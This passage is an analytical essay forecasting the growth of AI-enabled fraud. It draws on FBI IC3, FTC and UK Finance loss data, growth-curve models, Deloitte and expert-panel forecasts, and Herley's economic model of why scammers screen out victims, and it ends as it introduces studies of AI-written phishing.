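# Forecasting the growth of AI-enabled fraud from earlier fraud waves

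## What is being forecast, and from what data

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which the offender uses artificial intelligence for some step, such as writing messages, cloning a voice or holding a conversation with the victim. Internet fraud was already a large business before these tools existed. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Banks deciding what to spend on controls, and governments deciding what to require of banks, would like to know how much AI will add to these losses and how soon.

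There is little direct evidence of how fast AI-enabled fraud is growing. IC3 began counting complaints that mention AI only in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364, and a single year's count has no growth rate. Forecasters with so little data usually turn to a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to forecast a new one. For example, someone can estimate how long a bridge will take to build from how long similar bridges took. For AI-enabled fraud, the natural candidates are earlier frauds that grew after some technology made part of the offender's work cheaper. Three of them have long public records: business email compromise, card-not-present fraud and robocall scams.

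### The three earlier frauds

In business email compromise (BEC), an offender hacks or imitates a business email account and uses it to redirect a payment. Typically, a clerk receives what looks like a routine message from a supplier giving new bank details, then pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account. The FBI now also includes cases where the offender imitates a phone number or joins a virtual meeting. BEC cases are few and large. IC3 received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

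Card-not-present (CNP) fraud, which British banks also call remote purchase fraud, is the use of stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post. It has the opposite profile. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives 3,196,962 cases and £423.5 million in losses for 2025, or about £132 a case. The cardholder may play no part in the fraud, and the bank almost always refunds the money.

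A robocall is an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are legal, but some callers use them for fraud. The call-blocking company YouMail sorts robocalls into notifications, payment reminders, telemarketing and scams. It estimated that there were 52.5 billion robocalls of all kinds in the United States in 2025, as reported in Telecompetitor's *Robocall Volume Shows Little Sign of Decreasing*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, receives complaints about unwanted calls, and their most common topics include debt reduction, impostors, and medical and prescription matters.

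These frauds look different but share a common structure. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit office, described a scam as a sequence in which the scammer contacts the victim, engages the victim with a particular story and requests a payment. The sequence fits all three cases with two changes. An offender who holds stolen credentials can skip the story, and the payment is followed by cash-out, in which the offender moves the money beyond recovery, for example through other people's bank accounts or cryptocurrency.

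Robocalls made it cheaper to reach victims. A computer can dial far more numbers than a room full of people, and the FTC has traced overseas scam calls to internet-telephony companies that let them into the US phone network. But robocalls didn't make the scam much easier after the first few seconds of the call, because the person who picks up still has to believe the story and send money.

Business email compromise (BEC) made victims easier to persuade, because the offender uses the name of somebody they already trust, and they were often going to make a payment anyway. Cash-out remains the offender's weak point. A bank can sometimes freeze a transfer when the victim notices quickly, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) runs a team to help with this.

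Card-not-present (CNP) fraud made stolen credentials easier to use. To profit from a counterfeit physical card, a criminal needs a device attached to a cash machine to copy the card and, usually, a country whose shops have not moved to chip and PIN. Neither is needed to type a card number into a web page. Offenders now often have to persuade victims again, because many banks ask for a one-time passcode before approving an online purchase. UK Finance describes offenders who trick cardholders into disclosing it.

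AI appears to help fraudsters mainly with contact and persuasion. The uses the FBI lists include emails that imitate a chief executive's style, cloned voices of relatives in distress, and investment scams in which the offender generates thousands of different conversations. If so, AI makes these two steps easier but leaves cash-out about as hard as before, which gives some support to both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

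### Three meanings of "AI fraud growth"

The growth of AI fraud can mean growth in any of three quantities, and a forecast of one can be badly wrong if applied to another.

One quantity to forecast is the share of frauds that use AI. It cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually, and forecasters often model such a quantity with an S-shaped diffusion curve. For example, a share that starts at 5% and doubles every year reaches 80% after four years and cannot double again.

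Another is the uplift, the extra losses that occur because offenders have AI. It equals L − L₀, where L is the year's actual losses and L₀ is what they would have been if offenders had no AI. Nobody can observe L₀. An offender who switches from writing messages by hand to using a chatbot raises the share, but adds to the uplift only if the switch brings in more money.

Another quantity to forecast is total fraud losses, L, whatever tools the offenders used. Victims and banks bear these losses, and of the quantities one could forecast, this is the one official bodies come closest to recording.

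An example shows how much these can diverge. Suppose a small country has 1,000 frauds in the first year and 1,020 in the fifth, and each fraud costs its victim $10,000.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All frauds | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Frauds that use AI | 50 | 816 |
| Share that use AI | 5% | 80% |
| Total losses | $10.0 million | $10.2 million |

A newspaper in this country could truthfully report that AI-enabled fraud had grown sixteenfold (816 ÷ 50 = 16.3), but total losses have grown by only 2%. The simplest reading is that the same offenders changed their tools.

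The table does not determine the uplift, however. If offenders would have committed 1,000 frauds in year 5 without AI, as they did in year 1, L₀ is $10.0 million and the uplift is $0.2 million. But if banks had tightened their controls in the meantime, and the number of frauds without AI would have dropped to 600, L₀ is $6.0 million and the uplift is $4.2 million, about two-fifths of everything stolen. The records are identical in the two cases, so neither a flat total nor a rising one proves whether AI made a difference.

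Total losses tend to rise with the amount of money moving around, so economists who study payments often divide fraud by the value of transactions to get a fraud rate. In the UK Finance figures, losses on UK-issued cards fell about 4% between 2016 and 2025, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million, while the ratio of fraud to card turnover fell about a third, from 0.084% to 0.057%. The right measure depends on the question. A bank pricing its risk wants the rate, and a police force planning its workload probably wants the number of cases, which more than doubled over the same period, from 1,820,726 to 3,775,687.

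### Who keeps the records

No single body records all three of the earlier frauds, and the units differ from one record keeper to the next.

**IC3** takes online complaints from people and firms who believe they are victims of internet crime. FBI analysts review complaints as appropriate, adjust the losses and try to remove duplicates. Each complaint is given one crime type. The total includes crimes other than fraud, such as data breaches and ransomware. What the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud made up 45% of complaints and 85% of losses in 2025. A complaint can also carry a descriptor, which marks a tool or medium. The "AI Related" descriptor means only that the information in the complaint refers to AI. For the history of fraud, IC3 is mainly useful for its count of BEC. It has no separate line for robocalls or for CNP fraud, which falls into a broad group with cheque fraud and other card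 crime.

**Consumer Sentinel** is the FTC's database of consumer reports. It holds reports made directly to the agency and reports from nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, companies such as Microsoft, and IC3. In 2025 it received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Because IC3 feeds into Sentinel, adding their totals would count some losses twice. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) notes that the reports are unverified and do not come from a survey. Its loss figures include only reports of $1 to $999,999, which suits consumer scams but excludes the largest business losses.

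Both American databases rely on victims to report fraud, and most victims don't. The US government also has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the number of scams or the money lost to them, Bagdoyan told Congress. When auditors wanted to know how many IC3 complaints concerned scams, the FBI had to calculate the figure specially. For 2023, it came to about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses.

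**UK Finance**, the trade body for British banks and payment firms, collects its figures from its members, not from victims. It counts cases by card or account, so one person who loses money on two cards counts twice, and it leaves out failed attempts. Losses are gross, so they include money a bank later recovers. UK Finance separates unauthorised fraud, where a third party makes the payment without the account holder's approval, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where the offender deceives the account holder into sending the money. CNP fraud is unauthorised, while British BEC cases are mostly APP fraud, under headings such as invoice scams and chief-executive scams. Comparable APP figures go back only to 2020. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the first payment.

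Central banks publish data needed to calculate fraud rates. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board surveys debit card issuers every two years. In a February 2026 briefing, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City used those surveys to calculate CNP fraud rates, which it defines as the value of CNP fraud divided by the value of CNP transactions. The issuers surveyed handle more than two-thirds of ordinary debit card spending. The surveys exclude credit cards, and the results arrive late, with the 2023 data published in December 2025. According to an earlier Kansas City Fed briefing, the Board has published estimates covering credit, debit and prepaid cards together only for 2012, 2015 and 2016, which leaves a serious gap for anyone trying to trace a whole American CNP wave.

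**Call-volume trackers** count calls but do not measure the money lost. The best-known series is YouMail's *Robocall Index*, which begins in June 2015. YouMail estimates the national total from the tens of millions of calls its users receive each month. The company has told the US Senate that its data cover almost entirely calls that reach a handset, so better blocking on phone companies' networks would lower the index even if callers dialled as often as before. Americans received an estimated 48.7 billion robocalls in the twelve months to June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

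Complaints the FTC receives through the National Do Not Call Registry, the list of people who have opted out of sales calls, are a second measure of nuisance calls. They cover live callers as well as robocalls and are not included in the Sentinel fraud totals. FTC figures show that complaints in the 2025 fiscal year were about 48% below their 2021 level of roughly five million, while YouMail's annual totals stayed between about 50 and 55 billion over much the same period. People may have become less annoyed by the calls or given up complaining, or the mix of calls may have changed. Neither series shows which explanation is right or how much money the calls cost people.

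### Four views of the forecast

Forecasters can draw four different conclusions from this material. The first is that AI-enabled fraud should grow at roughly the pace of earlier waves, because past growth is the best guide. The second is that it will spread faster, because AI tools are cheap, already widely available and easy to use. The third is that growth will slow, or shift from one kind of fraud to another, as defences improve and stolen money stays hard to move. The fourth is that the data cannot support a forecast, because nobody knows how reported losses relate to real ones or what offenders would have stolen without AI.

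## The case for extrapolating past growth

Extrapolating from past losses avoids having to estimate how many offenders will use AI, how much more each of them will steal and how quickly banks will adapt. Nobody has good figures for any of these, but the growth of past losses already reflects the net effect of everything offenders and defenders did. In the past decade, offenders moved into cryptocurrency and fake trading platforms, and later got chatbots, while banks added checks and police raided call centres, and losses rose throughout. Extrapolation assumes that their efforts will keep producing roughly the same growth.

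Extrapolating past growth makes more sense if AI speeds up familiar crimes than if it creates new ones. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a forecast of cybercrime for 2026 to 2028, predicts that existing tactics will become faster and easier to scale, and that only some actors will exploit the most advanced models early. It cites OpenAI's finding that malicious users often work faster within methods they already had. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of how the cybercrime underground has taken up generative AI, found very little real disruption at the lower end of the trade. If that is right, AI is like earlier improvements in offenders' tools, and the growth those improvements produced is a reasonable guide to future growth. However, crimes that are faster and easier to scale could also grow faster, which limits this argument.

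Forecasters who expected growth to continue have also done fairly well. In May 2022 a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2022) asked whether IC3's total for that year would reach $9.0 billion, 30% more than the previous year's $6.9 billion. The 35 participants' final forecast was an 81% chance that it would, and the total was $10.3 billion. Stephen Cobb predicted $14.5 billion for 2024, 16% more than the $12.5 billion of 2023, but the total was $16.6 billion, as he acknowledged in *2024 sets a record for cybercrime losses* (2025). For the following year he correctly predicted more than $20 billion, as he noted in *Internet crime losses triple in three years* (2026), though losses had in fact doubled over that period. These are only three forecasts, but the one that missed was too low because it assumed growth would slow sooner than it did.

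### The IC3 loss series

The annual totals below come from the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* for 2019 to 2023 and from its 2025 report for the last two years. The 2024 complaint count is a rounded figure from the trade publication SecurityWeek. The growth rates are based on rounded totals, so the 2023 rate is 21% rather than the 22% the FBI calculated from exact figures.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on previous year | Complaints | Losses per complaint |
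|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | | 467,361 | $7,500 |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% | 791,790 | $5,300 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | 847,376 | $8,100 |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | 800,944 | $12,900 |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | 880,418 | $14,200 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | about 860,000 | $19,300 |
| 2025 | $20.877 billion | 26% | 1,008,597 | $20,700 |

The simplest way to extend such a series is to assume constant growth. If losses are L₀ in the starting year and grow at a rate g, then after t years they are

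L(t) = L₀ × (1 + g)^t

and the average rate between two known years, T years apart, is

g = (L_T ÷ L₀)^(1/T) − 1.

From 2019 to 2025, the annual growth rate g is (20.877 ÷ 3.5)^(1/6) − 1, or 35%. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), or about 2.3 years. For the last three years alone, the annual rate is (20.877 ÷ 10.3)^(1/3) − 1, or 27%, and the doubling time is just under three years.

Recorded losses also grew by about 35% a year over the whole decade. IC3 recorded about $1 billion of losses in 2015, according to the security association ASIS International, and (20.877 ÷ 1)^(1/10) − 1 is roughly 35%. This steadiness through a pandemic and several changes in the most common scams is probably the best evidence for extrapolating.

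Older data weaken the case for extrapolation. The FBI's 2025 report charts losses since 2001, showing $183 million in 2005 and about $1 billion in both 2010 and 2015. Losses grew by an average of at least 40% a year in the first of those five-year periods and hardly at all in the second. Someone who had extrapolated in 2010 would have expected more than $5 billion in 2015, about five times the actual figure. The chart gives only every fifth year before 2020, so losses may have stayed flat between 2010 and 2015 or fallen and recovered.

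A simple test on recent data, projecting each year's total from the average growth of the previous three years, gives a sense of the usual error.

| Year forecast | Growth over previous three years | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43% a year ($3.5bn to $10.3bn) | $14.8 billion | $12.5 billion | 18% too high |
| 2024 | 44% a year ($4.2bn to $12.5bn) | $18.0 billion | $16.6 billion | 8% too high |
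| 2025 | 34% a year ($6.9bn to $16.6bn) | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion | 7% too high |

A forecast of no change would have been 18% to 25% too low in the same years, so extrapolation was more accurate, though it was too high every time because growth was slowing. Errors also compound over longer horizons. If the same forecaster had used the 43% rate in 2022 to project three years ahead, the forecast for 2025 would have been $30.3 billion, which was 45% too high.

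Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complaints rose by only 27% while losses rose almost fivefold, so nearly all the growth came from losses per complaint, which became about four times as large. Robocalls and chatbots both make it cheap to contact many people, but if cheap contact had driven this growth, one might expect many more complaints. Chatbots can also sustain long conversations, though, which might produce bigger losses per victim.

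Investment fraud accounted for about half of the $8.4 billion rise in total IC3 losses between 2023 and 2025. Its losses grew from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion, and most of the 2025 figure ($7.2 billion) involved cryptocurrency. Losses to technical-support scams rose by $1.2 billion, while losses to BEC (covered below) rose by just $0.1 billion. A forecast that extends the growth in the IC3 total therefore depends more on investment fraud than on any other crime.

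*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses investment fraud to track AI-enabled fraud. It reports that complaints grew by a factor of about 1.5 and losses by about 1.3 from 2024 to 2025, and concludes, with low confidence, that offenders' use of AI probably grew too. The low confidence seems right, because investment fraud losses grew 38% in 2023, 44% in 2024 ($4.57 billion to $6.57 billion) and 32% in 2025, and those rates show no sign of a new technology pushing them up.

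### When growth slows

No quantity can double every two or three years forever. At 35% a year, losses reported to IC3 would pass $400 billion in 2035. Forecasters who want a curve that levels off usually take the logistic curve, the standard S-shaped diffusion curve:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the quantity at time t, such as the number of offenders using a method or the money they steal in a year. K is the saturation level, which N approaches over time. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs at the start, and t₀ is the midpoint, when N reaches half of K. The base of natural logarithms, e, is about 2.718.

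The proportional growth rate is r × (1 − N/K). When N is a tiny fraction of K, the rate is close to r and growth is almost exponential. The rate falls to half of r when N reaches half of K, and approaches zero as N nears the ceiling, K.

This is why the ceiling is hard to estimate early on. Suppose two frauds each cause $1 billion of losses in year 0 and have r = 0.30, which means growth of 35% a year while N is small. One has a ceiling of $50 billion and the other $500 billion.

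| Year | Ceiling of $50 billion | Ceiling of $500 billion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 4 | $3.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 8 | $9.2 billion | $10.8 billion | $11.0 billion |
| 12 | $21.4 billion | $34.2 billion | $36.6 billion |
| 16 | $35.6 billion | $97.9 billion | $121.5 billion |
| 20 | $44.6 billion | $223.5 billion | $403.4 billion |

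After four years, losses from the two frauds differ by about 4%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. The gap is wider in year 8, but that doesn't help much because a forecaster has to estimate r from the same data, and a fraud with no ceiling and r = 0.277 would also reach $9.2 billion that year. Real data are also noisy. When losses stand at a tenth of their ceiling, growth on a logistic curve with r = 0.30 has slowed only from 35% a year to 31%, while annual growth in the IC3 series has varied between 20% and 64%.

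Fitting the curve to the IC3 totals shows how bad the problem is. Three equally spaced points are enough to determine a logistic curve.

| Points used | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 2019, 2022, 2025 ($3.5bn, $10.3bn, $20.9bn) | about $33 billion |
| 2021, 2023, 2025 ($6.9bn, $12.5bn, $20.9bn) | about $61 billion |
| 2015, 2020, 2025 (about $1bn, $4.2bn, $20.9bn) | none |

The last row has no ceiling because losses grew by a factor of about 4.2 in the first five years and 5.0 in the next five, and a logistic curve's percentage growth rate never rises. All three rows end at the same 2025 figure, but depending on the years used in the fit, a forecaster could honestly report that fraud losses will level off in a few years or that they show no sign of doing so.

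The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer products, adds a reason for the S-shape. It suits the spread of a criminal technique fairly well. Some people adopt independently and others copy those who already have. If N people have adopted so far and m will do so eventually, the number of new adopters in a period is

(p + qN/m) × (m − N)

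where p measures independent adoption and q measures copying. Multiplying out gives pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N². While N is small the last term is negligible, and early data therefore reveal roughly pm and q − p. The eventual number m can be separated from p only through the last term, which becomes large enough to measure once adoption is well under way. The Bass model therefore has the same weakness as the logistic curve, and one more parameter to estimate.

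Sometimes a forecaster knows the upper limit without estimating it from the data. The share of frauds that use AI can't pass 100%, though it could settle well below that. Annual losses are limited only by the victims' wealth, and some forecasters assume a lower limit. Braue (2025), writing for the market-research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion in 2025, a figure that covers far more than reported fraud losses. He predicted that growth would flatten to 2.5% a year through 2031 because of the sector's "sheer economic weight". The 2.5% did not come from a curve fitted to data, and the same reasoning would have applied equally well at $5 trillion or $20 trillion.

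### Deloitte's $40 billion

In a May 2024 article on bank fraud, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte forecast total fraud losses of $40 billion and attributed their growth to AI, though the wording can be misread as saying that AI causes all of them. The $12.3 billion starting point is close to the $12.5 billion in total losses that IC3 recorded for 2023, most of which offenders could have stolen without AI. The uplift from AI is some unknown fraction of the $27.7 billion increase.

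Deloitte's staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data for "generative AI fraud risk", meaning how much they thought the technology would help offenders commit it. They then estimated each type's growth rate to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption, using historical trends and the judgement of the firm's fraud specialists. The total is the sum of the projected losses for all 26 types.

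Deloitte's method is sensible in outline, because frauds grow at different rates and projecting them separately shows which ones drive the total. But Deloitte didn't publish the scores, the growth rates, or how it turned scores into rates. Outsiders can't tell how much of the projected growth in investment fraud, for example, came from its history and how much from its AI score. Deloitte also gave no scenario without AI, so readers can't work out how much fraud it expects AI to add.

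Deloitte's stated compound growth rate of 32% also differs slightly from the rate its endpoints give, which is (40 ÷ 12.3)^(1/4) − 1, or 34%. Growth at 32% from $12.3 billion would reach $37.3 billion in 2027. The most likely explanation is that the firm rounded this up to $40 billion. At the end of the article, it refers to losses of "as much as US$40 billion", which reads more like the upper end of its expectations than a central estimate.

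Two years of results are now available.

| Year | Deloitte's endpoints, steady 34% growth | Deloitte's stated 32% growth | IC3 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2026 | $29.8 billion | $28.3 billion | |
| 2027 | $40.0 billion | $37.3 billion | |

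Losses have been close to the forecast so far. The 2024 total was almost exactly on the forecast path, and the 2025 total was 6% below the steeper version of the path and about 3% below the other. But to reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by 38% in each of the next two years ((40 ÷ 20.877)^(1/2) − 1), and they haven't grown that fast since 2022. If they grew at the 27% average of the last three years, they would reach $33.4 billion.

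Deloitte's figures for 2024 and 2025 would have been nearly as accurate if AI had added nothing to fraud losses, so their accuracy doesn't show that Deloitte was right about AI. Reported losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 43% a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. Multiplying the 2023 total of $12.5 billion by the growth of the previous four years gives a forecast of 12.5 × (12.5 ÷ 3.5), or $44.6 billion, for 2027. That calculation ignores generative AI, and its result is higher than Deloitte's AI-driven forecast.

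Deloitte's forecast for email fraud is a better test because it departs from the trend. Deloitte cited the FBI's 2022 count of 21,832 business email compromise (BEC) cases, with losses of about $2.7 billion. It estimated that losses to email fraud using generative AI could total about $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. In 2025 the FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses for all BEC, with or without AI. Even if all those cases had involved AI, losses would have to grow by 94% a year for two years to reach $11.5 billion ((11.5 ÷ 3.05)^(1/2) − 1). Adding the $216 million that victims lost to phishing and spoofing lowers that rate only slightly.

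Complaints that mention AI accounted for only $30 million of business email compromise (BEC) losses in 2025, but that is a weak test because a clerk who pays a false invoice usually doesn't know whether AI wrote it. The recorded BEC total includes these losses as long as victims report the fraud, even if they don't notice the AI. A large fall in reporting could hide some growth, but to explain the miss it would have to hide most of it. Deloitte offered the $11.5 billion only as an aggressive case, so the miss doesn't discredit the rest of the forecast. That case probably relied too much on how useful a fluent text generator could be for BEC. This usefulness doesn't lead to high growth if something else, such as the difficulty of moving the money afterwards, limits what offenders can steal.

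### A slower forecast from the same firm

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services later forecast authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in a report that shared three of its four authors with the 2024 forecast. Deloitte estimated that Americans lost $8.3 billion to APP fraud in 2024 and expected losses of $14.9 billion in 2028, which is growth of 16% a year ((14.9 ÷ 8.3)^(1/4) − 1). In an aggressive scenario, where AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences, losses reach $18.2 billion in 2028, which is growth of 22% a year.

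The growth rates in the APP forecast are much lower than in the earlier one, but this doesn't mean Deloitte halved its forecast, because the two measure different things. The APP forecast uses reports to the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database, not IC3 complaints, and covers only the 20 of Sentinel's 48 fraud categories that Deloitte judged most open to this kind of fraud. Sentinel's published loss figures also leave out the largest cases.

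Deloitte forecast much slower growth in fraud losses than its own data showed for previous years. It calculated that losses to authorized push payment (APP) investment scams rose more than fourteenfold between 2020 and 2024, to $4.6 billion, or over 90% a year. Losses to impostor scams grew 27% a year, from $960 million to $2.5 billion. These two categories made up most of the 2024 total, yet Deloitte projected that the total would grow only 16% a year, while naming generative and agentic AI (software that carries out tasks by itself) as likely drivers. Its forecasters must have assumed that growth would slow sharply even with AI. That is reasonable after a fourteenfold rise, but they could not have derived the slowdown from the data up to 2024 and had to rely on judgement.

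If AI-driven fraud outruns defences, losses in 2028 are 22% higher than in the baseline (18.2 ÷ 14.9). The uncertainty about past growth is considerably larger than this difference.

### What the expert panel expects

In its regular Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and members of the public. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The FBI had published its 2025 total shortly before. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

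| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $20.9 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These figures are the medians of the experts' forecasts. For 2031 in the rapid case, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be at least $93 billion.

Both the slow and rapid cases imply slower growth than the recent past. From $20.877 billion in 2025, losses would have to grow 14% a year to reach the slow case's $46 billion in 2031 ((46 ÷ 20.877)^(1/6) − 1), and 22% a year in the rapid case. Growth averaged 27% a year over the last three years. If that continued, losses would be about $86 billion in 2031, and if the next six years repeated the growth of the last six, they would be about $125 billion. Experts thought that, in a world where AI outdoes the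 best humans, losses had a one-in-four chance of reaching $93 billion or more. That would require growth of 28% a year, barely more than the recent average.

Growth in the yearly figures also slows, as it would on a diffusion curve. In the rapid case, losses grow 48% in 2026, 27% a year to 2028 and 12% a year after that. In the slow case, the rates are 20%, 18% and 10%. Each figure is a separate median, so no single expert necessarily had this path in mind. Still, the group expects growth to slow after 2028 in both cases, and in the rapid case the slowdown comes just as AI is supposed to be reaching its most capable.

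The 52% gap between the two 2031 medians is the survey's closest thing to an estimate of what AI adds to fraud losses, but offenders have AI in both scenarios, so the gap doesn't compare losses with and without it. The gap also mixes the effects of AI progress with differences that are only correlated with it. The forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion, although the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and nearly half of 2026 had passed when the experts answered. The experts may have thought that rapid progress would affect fraud almost immediately, or that if progress were rapid by 2030, criminals would already have better tools in 2026. It's hard to see how either could explain a $6 billion difference by December.

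In their written reasons, many respondents named AI-enabled deception, including deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages, as a main driver of future losses. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI favours attackers, that defenders are at a structural disadvantage, and that old computer systems and human behaviour will stay vulnerable. The institute's published highlights include no reasons from people who forecast low losses. Those reasons would have been useful, because the typical expert's forecast needs more explanation than the high ones do. A forecaster who believes that AI favours attackers but expects losses to grow more slowly than in the past must also believe that something else will slow their growth.

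## The case that AI fraud will spread faster

In a robocall scam a computer places the call, but a person has to talk to everyone who responds. Romance and investment scams often take weeks of conversation, and offenders have to pay or coerce people to do the talking. A chatbot can do it instead, and forecasters who expect AI-enabled fraud to outpace earlier waves see the need for human labour as the main limit on those waves.

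Chatbots also write well in languages the offender doesn't speak, which exposes people whom a small or difficult language used to protect. And because they are software, one offender can copy another's working set-up without recruiting or training anybody. That isn't entirely new, since autodiallers were software too, but it is more unusual for the tool to improve while it spreads. An autodialler from 2015 did much the same job in 2020, even if callers had found new ways to disguise their numbers. An offender who took up a commercial chatbot in 2023 has since received several better ones without any effort. The logistic curve treats the growth rate r and the ceiling K as constants, but a tool that keeps improving could raise both.

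### The cost of a conversation

A simple formula shows where cheap conversation matters:

profit = (contacts × response rate × conversion rate × loss per victim) − labour − cash-out cost

The response rate is the share of contacted people who answer, and the conversion rate is the share of people who answer and eventually pay, out of all who answer. Labour depends on how many people answer, whether or not they pay. Cash-out cost is what the offender gives up to move the money beyond recovery.

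Suppose, using invented numbers, that an offender sends 100,000 messages and 1% of recipients reply. Each victim loses $3,000, and cash-out takes 30% of that. A conversation costs $40 if a person conducts it and $2 if AI does, and both are equally persuasive. The offender can write to list A, where 2% of those who reply will pay, or list B, where 0.2% will.

| | List A, human | List A, AI | List B, human | List B, AI |
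|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Victims' losses | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of conversations | $40,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Cash-out cost | $18,000 | $18,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Profit | $2,000 | $40,000 | −$35,800 | $2,200 |

On list A, AI raises the offender's profit twentyfold, but victims lose the same amount as they would without it. The new losses come from list B, which nobody would have worked by hand. A conversation is profitable when the conversion rate exceeds the cost of the conversation divided by what the offender keeps per victim after cash-out. The break-even rate is 1.9% for a human ($40 ÷ $2,100) and 0.1% for AI ($2 ÷ $2,100).

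The uplift therefore depends on how many people fall between the two thresholds, which nobody has measured. In this example, one list like B adds a tenth to total losses, and ten would double them. Higher profits on list A could also draw in new offenders, but they would add to losses only if they found victims the existing offenders had missed. Once AI does the talking, cash-out makes up $18,000 of the offender's $20,000 in costs on list A, so limits on moving money matter more than before.

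### Why scammers turn people away

A decade before ChatGPT, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley studied how time spent on people who never pay reduces scammers' profits. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) looks at emails that promise the reader a share of a hidden fortune. In one online collection, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although many readers had come to associate Nigeria with this scam. Herley argues that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long exchange. An absurd email puts off people who would otherwise become suspicious after the scammer had spent hours on them. A more plausible email would bring in more victims, but also so many doubters that the scammer would earn less.

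Herley calls people who would end up paying "viable". If d is the viable share of the population, G the net gain from a viable person and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays, then pursuing everybody is profitable only when

d > C ÷ (G + C)

With G at $2,060 and C at $40, this gives the 1.9% threshold from the example above. If 1% of people are viable, the gain has to be at least 99 times the cost.

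When viable people are rarer than the threshold, the scammer has to choose. In Herley's model the scammer ranks people by how promising they look and works down the ranking until the next group would waste more effort than it brings in. That point comes where

(rise in share of viable people pursued) ÷ (rise in share of others pursued) = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

A lower C makes the right-hand side smaller, and the scammer goes further down the ranking.

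Herley did not consider AI, but lowering the cost, C, in his examples gives an idea of its effect. In one example, one person in 100 is viable and the gain is nine times the cost. The best strategy reaches 34% of viable people and 1.3% of everybody else. If the cost falls to an eleventh, so that the gain is 99 times the cost, the best strategy reaches 82% of viable people and 18% of everybody else. The number of victims rises 2.4-fold (0.818 ÷ 0.340), far less than the share of the population that the scammer talks to, which rises from 1.6% to 19%.

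The effect is larger when victims are rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 is viable, the gain is 100 times the cost, and the scammer can tell viable from non-viable people 95% of the time. Herley's curves imply that the scammer should pursue about 3.5% of viable people. A tenfold cut in cost raises that to about 21%, nearly six times as many victims. If the cost fell to zero, anybody who might pay would be worth pursuing, which is roughly how spam works. This is probably the best theoretical argument for rapid growth, because it implies that earlier scammers left most potential victims alone and that cheaper tools would let scammers reach them.

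Cheap AI conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley proposed, which was to send scammers plausible targets who never pay. This hurts scammers who spend hours on each target, but hardly affects those who spend cents.

Herley's model has limits as a forecast, though. The number of viable people in it is fixed, so a scammer who already reaches a third of them can at most triple the number of victims. It also includes only one scammer, while real scammers compete for the same people. And a person counts as viable only if the money can be taken irreversibly, so making conversations cheaper doesn't help a scammer defraud customers whose bank would stop the payment.

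### Tests of AI-written phishing

The formula assumes that AI persuades as well as a person does. Researchers have tested this mostly with phishing emails, which are meant to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password.

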